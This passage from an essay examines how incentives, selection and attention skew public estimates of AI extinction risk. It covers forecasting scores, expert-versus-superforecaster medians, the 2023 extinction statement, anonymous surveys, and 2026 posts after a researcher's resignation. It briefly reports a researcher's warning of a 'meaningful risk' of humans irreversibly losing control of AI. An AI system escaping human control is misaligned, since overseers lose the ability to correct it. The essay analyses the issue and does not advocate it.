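The fullest published argument about which way probability estimates are skewed is that forecasters overstate the danger. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then keep hearing that message from colleagues. They also think that giving a high probability of doom seems to have become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. Only the last of these effects is clearly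 a distortion caused by incentives, since the first two are selection and sincere bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the way forecasting sites score predictions. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But this score rewards her for reporting the average of her range. If she thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is about 5%, which looks like the high end but is her honest estimate.

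Their point about checking forecasters is stronger. They compared an imaginary forecaster who always knows the true probability with an otherwise identical one who never goes below 1%. Showing reliably with the logarithmic score that the first was better would take around a hundred million forecasts. So someone could have a good record on ordinary questions and still greatly overstate rare dangers.

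Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure any of these biases or compare them with the pressures to sound calm, but they report results that show how much the estimated risk depends on who counts as an expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The difference is 2.1 in log odds, larger than any push in the invented example. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their survey respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, so a listener can reasonably include both groups. The weight given to each group could change the estimate more than any correction for motives.

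### The correction in 2015, 2023 and 2026

In 2015, when people who warned about AI got little but skepticism in return, a listener should have assumed the risk was a little higher than academics' calm statements suggested, and discounted the few public warnings only slightly. Altman's warnings deserved a larger discount because OpenAI was then looking for money and staff. Forecasts of when AI would arrive needed a different correction, because the people who volunteered them were disproportionately those who expected it soon. After these corrections, the field would still have looked calm if every expert's view had counted equally.

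By 2023 the pressures on experts had changed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* noted that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe dangers, and offered a single sentence that experts could sign together. Its organizers wanted signatures, so they had a reason to stress this difficulty, but the long list of prominent signatories must have reduced it. An academic's estimate therefore needed a smaller upward adjustment than in 2015, although LeCun and Ng were still mocking such fears. A campaigner's estimate needed a larger downward adjustment because the press was now paying attention. The heads of AI companies signed too, but the statement contains no probability that could be converted to log odds.

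For the final step, a listener could at least use the anonymous 2023 Expert Survey. Its medians of 5% and 10% needed little correction for fear or the desire for fame, and they reflected the views of far more people than the famous experts' statements did. But respondents had seen well-known colleagues sign two public letters that year, so some may have moved their answers toward those colleagues' views.

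In 2026 the pressures in both directions were stronger. A warning from an employee who spoke up after seeing the response to Coxon should be discounted slightly more than Coxon's. There is also less fear of speaking up to correct for at Anthropic than at a company whose leaders rejected such warnings.

The procedure can't be applied to many of that year's warnings because they don't give a probability. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). If "meaningful" could be anything from 1% to 30%, the uncertainty is 3.7 in log odds, which is much larger than any plausible effect of the rewards. Hinton did give a figure that week, telling the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable, but he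 had probably already allowed for other people's views.

Attention was also uneven among the posts that followed Coxon's resignation. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of them with their view counts. Hubinger's had about 40 million views. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who called Coxon's fears common among colleagues, had 2 million, and Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, had 1 million. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, had half a million. Hubinger's post received 92% of the four posts' combined views, a larger share than the campaigner's in the invented example. He also posted first and leads a research team, so his high estimate of the risk wasn't the only reason for his larger audience.

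Most researchers in the survey that Sandle reported favored slowing or stopping, but the missing probabilities can't be inferred from that, because researchers with different estimates of the risk could all want a slowdown. Someone who learned about experts' opinions mainly from those posts would have to adjust their view toward the results of the anonymous surveys to get a fair picture of the field, even if all four people wrote exactly what they believed.
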